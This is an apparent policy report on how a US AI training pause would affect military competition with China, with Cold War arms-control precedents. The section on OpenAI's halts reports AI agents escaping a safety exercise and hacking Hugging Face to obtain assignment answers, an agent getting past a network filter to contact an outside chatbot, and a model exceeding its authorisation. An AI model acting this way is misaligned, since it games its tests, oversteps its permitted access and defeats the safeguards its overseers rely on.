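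At a parade in September 2025, China also showed unmanned ground vehicles, drones and autonomous aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Spectators could not judge how well the software inside them makes decisions.

Most of the detail comes from requests for bids, which show what Chinese units want. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Units asked for tools to find American ships and submarines, make and detect deepfakes, and recognise people by their walk. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA is particularly interested in software that supports commanders' decisions, because it distrusts its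 own officers' judgement.

Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out many ideas and expects some to fail. The documents do not show which products worked or entered service, and the study could not cover classified purchases. Many of the requested systems, such as programs that recognise ships or radio signals, would be too small for a moratorium on frontier models to affect.

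Later requests mention large language models by name. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe one from August 2025 for a system that would use DeepSeek to translate, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Another was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber operations training range that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" functions.

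McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models. Their examples show that units have asked for these models, which is a slightly weaker claim, and they acknowledge that their documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. Even so, a military that names a particular company's model in its specifications has probably gone beyond general enthusiasm for AI.

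The U.S. Intelligence Community's annual threat assessment (2026) adds little about military use. It calls China the "most capable competitor" in AI and says China aims to replace the United States as the world leader by 2030, but these are judgements about China's general ability and ambitions. Its chapter on AI names no Chinese military system that uses a language model, and mentions that AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts without saying whose. American agencies presumably know more than they publish, so the omission is only weak evidence that no such system exists.

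### How many months until Chinese forces catch up

Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by L months, and the PLA takes another R months to field a model after its release. If American training stops in month 0 and Chinese companies keep their old pace, one of them will release a model as good as the best American one in month L. The PLA will field it R months later, so it will reach the frozen American level in month L + R.

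The values of L below come from the published estimates. The values of R are illustrative, because no public source measures how quickly the PLA fields new models. One month is the Pentagon's target, applied to China. Six months is the upper end of the deadlines that Probasco and colleagues often found, though those deadlines run from contract signing and cover a whole system. Two years represents a military that is slow to trust new software.

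Under the fastest of these assumptions, Chinese forces catch up after 5 months, with a 4-month gap in the models and a 1-month lag in fielding them. The middle case gives 6 + 6 = 12 months and the slowest 7 + 24 = 31. The uncertainty about the PLA's fielding lag therefore matters far more than the uncertainty about the model gap.

American forces would also keep receiving better models after the freeze began. If their fielding lag is A months, the last model from before the freeze reaches them in month A. Their lead over Chinese forces in fielded models starts at L + R − A months, stays there until month A, and then shrinks to zero by month L + R. The table uses an American lag of one month, which is the Pentagon's target, and of seven months, which is about how long ChatGPT took to reach GenAI.mil after its announcement.

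| Case | Chinese forces reach the frozen level | American lead at the start, with a one-month lag | American lead at the start, with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Month 5 | 4 months, shrinking after month 1 | None, as China is already 2 months ahead |
| Middle | Month 12 | 11 months, shrinking after month 1 | 5 months, shrinking after month 7 |
| Slow | Month 31 | 30 months, shrinking after month 1 | 24 months, shrinking after month 7 |

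In one of these combinations, Chinese forces have better models than American forces even before the freeze, although American companies are ahead. The Pentagon could remove that disadvantage by approving models faster, and could still do so during a freeze.

A slow American fielding process delays the harm from a freeze but does not prevent it. If companies stopped training for three months and the Pentagon took seven months to field a model, its staff would notice no change until month 7. New models would then stop arriving for about three months, perhaps long after training had resumed.

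The PLA's fielding lag must also vary by unit. A Chinese cyber team could download an open-weight model the day it was released and run it on its own servers, so its lag might be a few weeks. A logistics network with thousands of users would take much longer. A one-sided freeze would therefore affect cyber units first, probably within four to eight months, while American supply officers might keep their advantage for years.

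American agencies could download the same open models, which would slightly reduce their disadvantage. Congress has banned the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to The Cipher Brief. If the law allowed testing, the agencies could still use such models to learn which flaws a Chinese attacker was likely to find. But this would work only while Chinese companies published their best models, and they might stop once they were ahead.

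### Whether China would keep its pace

A change in China's pace alters only L, because the PLA still needs R months to field a model. If Chinese companies worked at half their former speed, a six-month gap would take twelve months to close. Stolen weights would close it immediately. The results for the three cases are:

| What happens to China's pace | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
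| Falls by half | 9 months | 18 months | 38 months |
| Stays the same | 5 months | 12 months | 31 months |
| Rises by half | About 4 months | 10 months | About 29 months |
| China steals the best American model on the first day | 1 month | 6 months | 24 months |

A shortage of advanced chips is the most likely reason for a slowdown. McFaul and Bresnick argue that limits on chip sales hold back the PLA as well as Chinese companies, because the PLA uses the companies' models, which are the most capable in the country. They found hundreds of military requests for American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. One laboratory wanted sixteen export-controlled Nvidia H100s for research with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. The documents do not show how many such chips the PLA has received.

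The shortage may hurt China less while it is catching up than afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, while its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about eleven times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5 and scored less than two points lower. Matching a level that someone else has reached seems to take far less computing than getting there first. Once Chinese companies had passed the frozen American models, they would have to do more of the compute-intensive exploration themselves.

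Much the same is true of *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese companies have reportedly distilled American models. Under a freeze, they could still buy access to the last American models but would have no newer ones to copy. Distillation could therefore keep helping them until they neared the frozen level, but would be of little use beyond it.

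American companies could make copying harder by restricting access to their strongest models. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, though ahead of GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, explains the gap. One plausible reason is that a distilled model learns only from the answers the original model gives, and American companies block many cyber requests. If so, China might take longer to catch up in cyber operations than in office work.

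Chip sales to China could shorten the American lead. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to seek licences to sell its H200 chips there. A freeze might increase the pressure for such sales, because American laboratories would need fewer chips for training and Nvidia would look for other customers. Leah Siskind, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, pointed The Cipher Brief to two bills that would help, one giving Congress a review of advanced chip sales to adversaries and the other addressing distillation. If the United States chose to stop training alone, it would have a strong reason to pass both bills first.

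Theft would be the most damaging change, and a freeze would make it more rewarding. A stolen model is outdated within a year while training continues, but during a freeze it would stay as good as anything the Americans have. The likelihood of theft is hard to judge from public evidence because neither thieves nor victims have much reason to disclose it. American intelligence agencies consider China the most active and persistent cyber threat to the country's government and private networks.

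AI-assisted research could also speed up China's AI development. Chinese developers can use existing models to write code and plan experiments. If each new model helped them build the next one faster, their pace would keep increasing during the freeze. They would still need chips to run the experiments, so a chip shortage would limit the gain.

It is therefore reasonable to assume that Chinese companies would keep their current pace for the first six months or so, when they could follow a path that others had already taken, but this assumption is much less reliable for the years after that. American planners can estimate when China would catch up more confidently than how far ahead it would be a year later.

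### When adoption matters more than the model

Some experts think the gap between models matters less than how militaries use them. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and connects them to better data. The article goes further and calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" for the military, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology.

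The calculation partly supports this view. In the slow case, 24 of the 31 months come from the PLA's own delays. Under the formula for the American lead, L + R − A, cutting the Pentagon's fielding lag by six months would also add as much to the lead as pushing American companies six months further ahead, and would probably cost much less.

But a few months' difference between models can mean almost nothing in one kind of work and a great deal in another. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview the same tests, with these results:

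| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Repairing real software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% |

On the science questions, the Chinese model is good enough. A staff officer who wanted help with technical reports would gain more from a GLM-5.2 connected to the relevant files than from a Mythos that could not open them. Estes's argument applies to this kind of work, and to translation, supply planning and searching archives. It applies poorly to cyberattacks, because easier access to a model helps little if the model cannot build the attack.

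Adoption also matters more than quality on battlefields far from a data centre, because an enemy will try to cut the link to the cloud. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, whereas a unit could carry an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI does publish open models, but its gpt-oss-120b from August 2025 scored more than ten points below China's Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's index. Chinese forces may therefore already have the better choice of models for use without the cloud.

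It is far from certain that China adopts military AI faster than the United States. The Cipher Brief claims that Beijing can put its technology companies to work for the military "tomorrow", while Washington must first pass a law. CSET's evidence suggests that the Chinese process is slower than that. The PLA asks for bids much as other armed forces do, many of its requests exclude companies less than three years old, and a good deal of its AI buying still goes to state-owned firms. Probasco and colleagues conclude more cautiously that leading in models does not guarantee that the American military will lead in using them.

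### The same calculation from Beijing

A one-sided pause would appeal even less to a Chinese planner than to an American one. If China stopped alone while six months behind, it would have no lead to protect it, and after a year it would be eighteen months behind.

An American freeze would suit Beijing if Chinese planners believed it was real. They cannot see which models American laboratories hold back, so a cautious planner would assume that the American lead was larger than the published estimate of four to seven months, and might suspect that training was continuing in secret.

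If both countries stopped training on the same day, China's models would stay behind American ones for as long as the freeze lasted. The American intelligence agencies write that Beijing has long suspected Washington of trying to contain China's development and is working to depend less on American chips and AI. A proposal that kept China in second place while export controls remained in force would confirm that suspicion. China might prefer a ceiling at the level of the best American model, which would give it time to catch up, and the Pentagon would dislike that ceiling for the same reason.

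A mutual freeze might nevertheless help Chinese forces more than Chinese companies. In the slow case, with an American fielding lag of seven months, the PLA's models start 24 months behind the Pentagon's. During a freeze, the PLA could spend two years fielding the models that Chinese companies already had, and the gap would shrink to the seven months between the two countries' best models. In the fast case, China's two-month lead in fielded models would become a four-month deficit, because the Pentagon would finally install the better models that American companies had already released. A mutual freeze therefore favours whichever side has been slower to field its country's existing models, and Beijing's interest in one may depend on how honestly the PLA reports its delays.

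Some indirect evidence suggests that Beijing might be willing to discuss limits while it is behind. The American agencies think that China's fear of Golden Dome is probably pushing it towards international arms-control talks, particularly about the missile shield's planned space-based parts. This suggests that Chinese leaders see some value in restraining a technology in which the United States is ahead, although it is an American reading of Chinese motives, and missile defence is a different problem from AI training.

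## OpenAI's halts and the Sanders–Casar bill as one-sided pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training in August 2026, and again in September, while its competitors carried on. Between the two halts, two members of Congress announced a bill that would impose a pause across the United States. No armed force is known to have suffered from OpenAI's halts, which were either short or involved models the military probably did not have yet. The bill would stop far more, and the harm to the military would depend on how long the pause lasted and whether it covered defence.

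### What OpenAI stopped

Both halts followed incidents with OpenAI's agents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that in July more than a thousand of them escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, in early August. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that prepares its latest models for release. Its post *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Astra came out on 3 September.

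The September halt was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the halt to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

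OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, but it is unclear whether it has resumed. There is no public report of a defence customer losing access to a model because of either halt. GenAI.mil's users had only just received GPT-5.4 Terra, an older model than GPT-6.1 Astra, so a pause on the most capable models probably did not affect them. The shelving of Astra also did not trigger the Pentagon's 30-day rule.

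The September halt also covered inference, which a training moratorium would not restrict. An agent that searches files or runs code uses tools, so if OpenAI had applied the same restriction to its customers, a military office could have lost a working system overnight. A company that fears its model will misbehave has reason to restrict the finished model as well as the next one.

### What the bill would stop

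Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. They introduced it on 23 September, according to their later press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives 3 September as the date of introduction, but the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the bill "forthcoming" that day in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) still listed it among the bills awaiting introduction on 16 September.

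The bill would pause the development of advanced AI and permanently ban "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The pause is the part that resembles a training moratorium. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The sponsors' press releases give no figure, so this threshold should be treated with some caution.

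At that limit, an American company could still train a model on the scale of China's Kimi K2.5, but not one on the scale of GPT-5, which probably took over six times the permitted computation. Armed forces could use a thousand times as much computation for training as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows without permission, which is probably more than enough to train a model on any military archive.

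The limit's effect would depend largely on whether it counted the computation used to train the original model. If it did, a system like GPT-5 would be over the limit before anyone changed it, and agencies could post-train only smaller or older models. If the limit applied only to each new run, Anthropic's engineers at the NSA could go on adapting Mythos.

The ban on superintelligence could also reach models already in use because, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it covers deploying and acquiring such systems as well as developing them. Sanders and Casar first defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. On the day they published that definition, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for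 AI that equals human reasoning. Under that definition, a regulator could have argued that Astra was already illegal. The version of 23 September requires a system to exceed human abilities, which makes the ban less likely to cover today's models.

Cyber units would have more to fear from the bill's list of dangerous capabilities. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors also want a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to supervise the removal of capabilities such as conducting "unauthorized cyberattacks". The NSA's operations are presumably authorised, but a model needs the same skills to break into a network whether or not somebody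 has approved the attack. The department would have to decide whether limiting who can use Mythos is enough or whether Anthropic must weaken the model.

The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. NSPM-11's protection for fielded systems would not prevent this, because an Act of Congress overrides the memorandum. So even if the pause let an agency keep all its models, the agency might still lose one under another part of the same law.

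The pause would end when the new department was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The sponsors give no date, and the condition does not depend on what China does. The administration of the day would therefore have a lot of control over the length of the pause. A president who disliked the pause could set up the department quickly and approve weak rules, while one who favoured it could take years over them. Defence planners would have to prepare for both a short pause and a long one.

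### Whether it would bind the armed forces

The bill's sponsors say "no person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. Those words clearly cover Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon's other suppliers, whoever their customer is. It is less clear whether they cover the Pentagon itself. American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* in 2019. "Entity" is broader and might include an agency.

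The penalties seem designed for the private sector. A company could lose its legal existence, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and Tom's Guide describes prison terms of up to 20 years for certain company decision-makers and for individuals outside a company who recklessly break the law. Neither penalty would obviously work against a defence ministry. The sponsors' summary and press releases mention no exception for national security, but they may have left one out, and a definition elsewhere in the bill could settle whether it covers the military.

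If the bill bound companies but not agencies, the exemption would do little for the Pentagon, which buys its frontier models from companies. Before passing the bill, Congress might extend it to agencies or exempt the companies' work for them.

### With and without a defence exemption

Exempting suppliers as well as agencies from the pause would keep the NSA from falling behind in cyber operations, but it would also give every laboratory a reason to find a military sponsor for its next model. A general-purpose model trained for the Pentagon during the pause could be sold commercially the day the pause ended, so companies that stopped training would lose to companies with defence contracts.

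If the moratorium exempted military models, Chinese planners would have little reason to think that the United States had stopped. Evidence of a very large American training run, which would suggest a violation if there were no exemption, might instead point to a legal run, and its military purpose would make it more alarming. American officials could promise that exempt models would only defend networks, but a model that can find flaws in networks can also be used to attack them.

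An exemption would also work against the bill's main purpose. Sanders and Casar fear that developers will lose control of their systems, and they cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence. A model trained for cyber operations is more likely than most to have the skills for such an attack. The armed forces might be more careful than a company under commercial pressure, but secrecy would keep outside experts from checking their safeguards.

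Congress could instead exempt only post-training for defence. Agencies could then repair and adapt the models they have deployed, but no one could build successors, so this narrower exemption would help the NSA little.

| Version of the pause | Military models | What a very large training run would mean to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies and suppliers exempt | Keep improving | The United States is still training |
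| Only agencies' own training exempt | Improve if agencies find the chips and staff | It may be legal, so it proves little |
| Only defence post-training exempt | Receive repairs and adaptations | It is probably a violation |
| No exemption | Change only through work below the limit | It is probably a violation |

Without any exemption, the armed forces would be fully exposed to a rival's progress. They could not keep one laboratory working on cyber defence if Chinese models improved faster than expected. The pause would be more believable abroad, but that would not oblige China to join it.

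### The government's objections

Stanley made his remark about "unilateral disarmament" on 23 September, the day the sponsors introduced the bill and hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in the United States. MeriTalk reports that Stanley acknowledged risks but wanted to maintain American dominance in AI. The Pentagon would keep its models during a pause, so he presumably feared it would lose its lead over China.

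Stanley also said that American companies were ahead and would stay there. If the lead is that secure, it could survive a short pause, though he presumably meant that they would keep it by continuing to train. A defence exemption would probably not satisfy him either, because he said the department wants to harness the laboratories' "commercial dominance", and the pause would interrupt their commercial work even if military projects continued.

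President Trump objects on broader grounds. He has argued that China would benefit from American restrictions, and on 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also said that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If only one country can win, any delay looks dangerous, although a large lead makes a brief delay less so. On 14 September he had called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". If he is right, the bill has little benefit to weigh against its drawbacks, and a pause would seem pointless even if China observed it too. A promise of Chinese compliance would therefore address only part of his objection.

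The Trump administration has nevertheless accepted some controls. In June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The White House's SI Force ("SI" stands for "superintelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence") has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They also describe three rival bills that would let a Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before each release, which they say would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

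The Pentagon could tolerate that approach more easily than a national pause. If a regulator blocked one company's model, the others could keep improving theirs, and the Pentagon now buys from several companies. But a supplier whose model failed the review would have no new model to deliver, and its competitors might soon build models with the same problem.

The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to become law soon. It faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but bills lapse when a new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If it passed, Trump could veto it.

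### How much a short pause would cost

Supporters of a pause can argue that it has little downside while the United States is ahead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make a related case for extending the American lead over China, partly to gain time to manage risks and partly for leverage in negotiations. They do not endorse an immediate pause and are unsure whether slowing down would do more good than harm. If automated AI research became dangerous enough, they would want companies to move resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. That would suit military users who are not yet making full use of their current models.

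The size of the cost depends on the length of the pause. Take the middle case for China, in which its companies are six months behind and its armed forces need another six months to field a model. If both countries otherwise advance at the same pace, each month of an American pause takes a month off the American lead. The table shows the lead once the delay has reached military users, for Pentagon fielding lags of one and seven months:

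| Length of American pause | Lead in released models | Lead in fielded models, one-month lag | Lead in fielded models, seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 months | 11 months | 5 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| 6 months | None | 5 months | China 1 month ahead |
| 12 months | China 6 months ahead | China 1 month ahead | China 7 months ahead |

The Pentagon is still ahead in every column of the table after a three-month pause, but in none after a year. The bill's pause could easily last a year, because the government would have to create a cabinet department before the pause could end. Cyber units would lose their lead sooner than the table indicates, because their Chinese counterparts can probably field models faster.

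Chinese companies also keep any gains they make during a pause, so the American lead stays smaller after training resumes unless American companies then move faster than Chinese ones. Under the bill, American companies might recover part of the loss, because they could continue smaller experiments and plan their next runs during the pause.

### The sponsors' reply

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The sponsors answer this partly through the bill, which would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. It would also use export controls to help stop other countries from building it. Sanders has separately urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi.

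This answers the charge that the sponsors would leave AI development to China, but it does not remove the military disadvantage. The American pause would begin whether or not the talks succeeded. The agreements would also target superintelligence, while the pause applies to models well below that level. China could sign a ban on superintelligence, comply with it, and still train a better model for breaking into American networks.

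Export controls would help more directly if they slowed Chinese training, though they might also make Beijing less willing to negotiate. Stopping first could show good faith, or it could give up something American negotiators might have traded for a Chinese halt. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the American advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal.

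Congress could limit the risk by letting the pause expire after three months unless China joined it. The armed forces would then know the most they could lose, and American negotiators could give Beijing a deadline. Someone would still have to judge whether China had stopped, and if they wrongly concluded that it had, the pause would still be one-sided.

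## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 and the Soviet biological weapons programme

Cold War rivals twice promised to limit their weapons programmes without a reliable way to check on each other. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, and the Soviet Union ended the pause nearly three years later with a long series of tests. In 1972 the same countries signed a ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly broke on a huge scale. Neither failure seems to have done the United States lasting military harm, but mostly for reasons that would not apply to AI models.

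### How both sides came to stop testing

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and the fallout frightened people around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes an American government divided over whether to stop testing. President Eisenhower thought a halt would improve the country's image. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed the bombs, believed the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt, which put pressure on Washington to follow.

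That summer, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a halt to testing. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground ones down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide whether inspectors could visit a suspicious site. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) nevertheless welcomed their finding that supervision was "technically possible". He offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations on 31 October if the Soviet Union did too.

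All three countries hurried to test before the deadline. The United States stopped on time with its series incomplete. The Soviet Union kept testing for a while at another site, and Eisenhower soon complained about it. A training moratorium with an announced starting date would give AI laboratories the same reason to hurry.

### The dispute over underground tests

An underground explosion sends out shock waves much like a small earthquake's, so a distant instrument may record a tremor without showing its cause. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet negotiators demanded a veto over these visits and wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at each monitoring post.

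New American data made agreement harder. After recalculating the results of an underground test, American scientists decided that seismographs could not accurately detect explosions below 20 kilotons, according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. Burr and Montford write that this conclusion later proved too pessimistic. Scientists also realised that exploding a bomb in a large cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less. *Arms Control and Disarmament*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that a British and American group was already studying this "large hole" problem in 1959.

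No verification scheme could have ruled out cheating. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, would have accepted a scheme that made cheating risky enough to deter it, but conservative senators wanted one without gaps. In later talks the Americans came down from 20 inspections a year to perhaps five or six, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hinted at two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A country may refuse inspections to hide weakness rather than cheating, and its rival will have trouble telling which.

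### A pause without an end date

In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their testing halts to the end of December. The Soviet Union then promised not to test until somebody else did. Time observed that this left Washington to choose between letting the pause continue and taking the blame for ending it. Herter suggested continuing week by week while reserving the right to resume, according to the *Memorandum of Meeting* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. On 29 December, Eisenhower declared the United States "free to resume" testing but promised to give notice first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). He said weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue.

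From January 1960, the United States promised little more than to give warning before its next test. The Soviet pledge depended on what other countries did, and France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb that February. Even so, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not resume testing until September 1961. After their commitments weakened, the pause apparently continued because each government wanted to avoid the embarrassment of resuming first.

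The United States had meanwhile become less able to resume testing. According to notes in the *DMA Central File*, a collection of Atomic Energy Commission papers, the Nevada site had no budget for test readiness between June 1960 and early 1961, only money for research on detecting underground explosions. In January 1961 an official asked for a plan to carry out about six of the most important tests within three to six months, without giving the impression that testing was imminent. On 8 August the White House requested a standby plan for resuming tests, according to *August 1961*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

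### What the Soviet preparations were worth

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and did so two days later, during a crisis over West Berlin. American intelligence knew of the announcement in advance, though apparently not by much, since *Editorial Note*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes officials drafting a reply by telephone that evening. Standard tallies list 59 Soviet tests before the end of the year. The largest, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

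President Kennedy responded with a small underground test on 15 September. He said the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", according to Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*. American tests in the atmosphere did not begin until the following April. The United States held 10 tests in 1961. In 1962 it held 96 and the Soviet Union held 79.

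Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet bomb designer, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told the scientists of his decision to resume testing on 10 July 1961. The laboratories could not have designed and built dozens of bombs in the seven weeks before the tests began, so they had presumably done much of the work during the pause. This did not violate the moratorium, which covered explosions but left both sides free to continue research.

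Arms-control experts call a sudden or secret return to a forbidden activity "breakout". The head start it gives is roughly the time the rival takes to notice plus the time the rival takes to get ready. In 1961 the United States noticed the Soviet tests at once, but it needed two weeks to carry out a small underground test and nearly eight months to test in the atmosphere, where both sides could try out their largest weapons.

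Those months gave Soviet scientists useful results and shocked Washington, but there is little sign of a lasting Soviet lead. Within a year the United States was testing more often than the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev's memoirs suggest he still thought his country was behind. The damage to trust may have been greater. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed another "uncontrolled moratorium", according to *October 1961* from the State Department's Office of the Historian.

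In August 1963 the three governments avoided the inspection problem by banning all tests except underground ones. That spring, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could preserve American superiority. They accepted the treaty after the White House met their conditions on further testing and better monitoring.

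### A treaty without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. It does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It set up Biopreparat, which ostensibly made vaccines and medicines while it developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas tell its history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). By some estimates, the whole programme employed up to about 60,000 people at its peak, including those in military laboratories. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, said that a plant he had managed in Kazakhstan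 could make 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year if war came.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

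The breach stayed hidden for so long partly because vaccine and weapons factories use much of the same equipment, so satellite photographs of a building could not show the purpose of the work inside. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. Even then, the British and American governments raised the matter mostly in private, partly to protect their relations with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that Russia had inherited an illegal programme and that military work had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

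Without inspections, Soviet officials also could not tell whether the Americans were keeping their promise. Alibek wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the United States was cheating until he toured its former weapons sites in December 1991 and found them abandoned or converted. He had a motive to believe this, since it helped justify his work, but a visit 15 years earlier might have removed one argument for continuing the programme.

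The United States gave up very little by complying with the treaty. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and kept a programme of defensive research. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) explains that officials doubted the weapons' military value. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, and the United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. This judgement would look much worse if the Soviet Union had ever used its stockpile.

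### The American testing halt since 1992

The US military has gone without explosive nuclear tests since 1992. By then the country had carried out 1,054 of them, and the Soviet Union, its main rival, had just collapsed. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces assess whether the weapons are still safe and reliable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). They rely on computer models and on experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, requested $4.2 billion for the supporting research and engineering in fiscal 2026. It also stays ready to test again within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. A former deputy head of the agency said in Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025)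 that scientists understand the weapons better now than at the height of testing.

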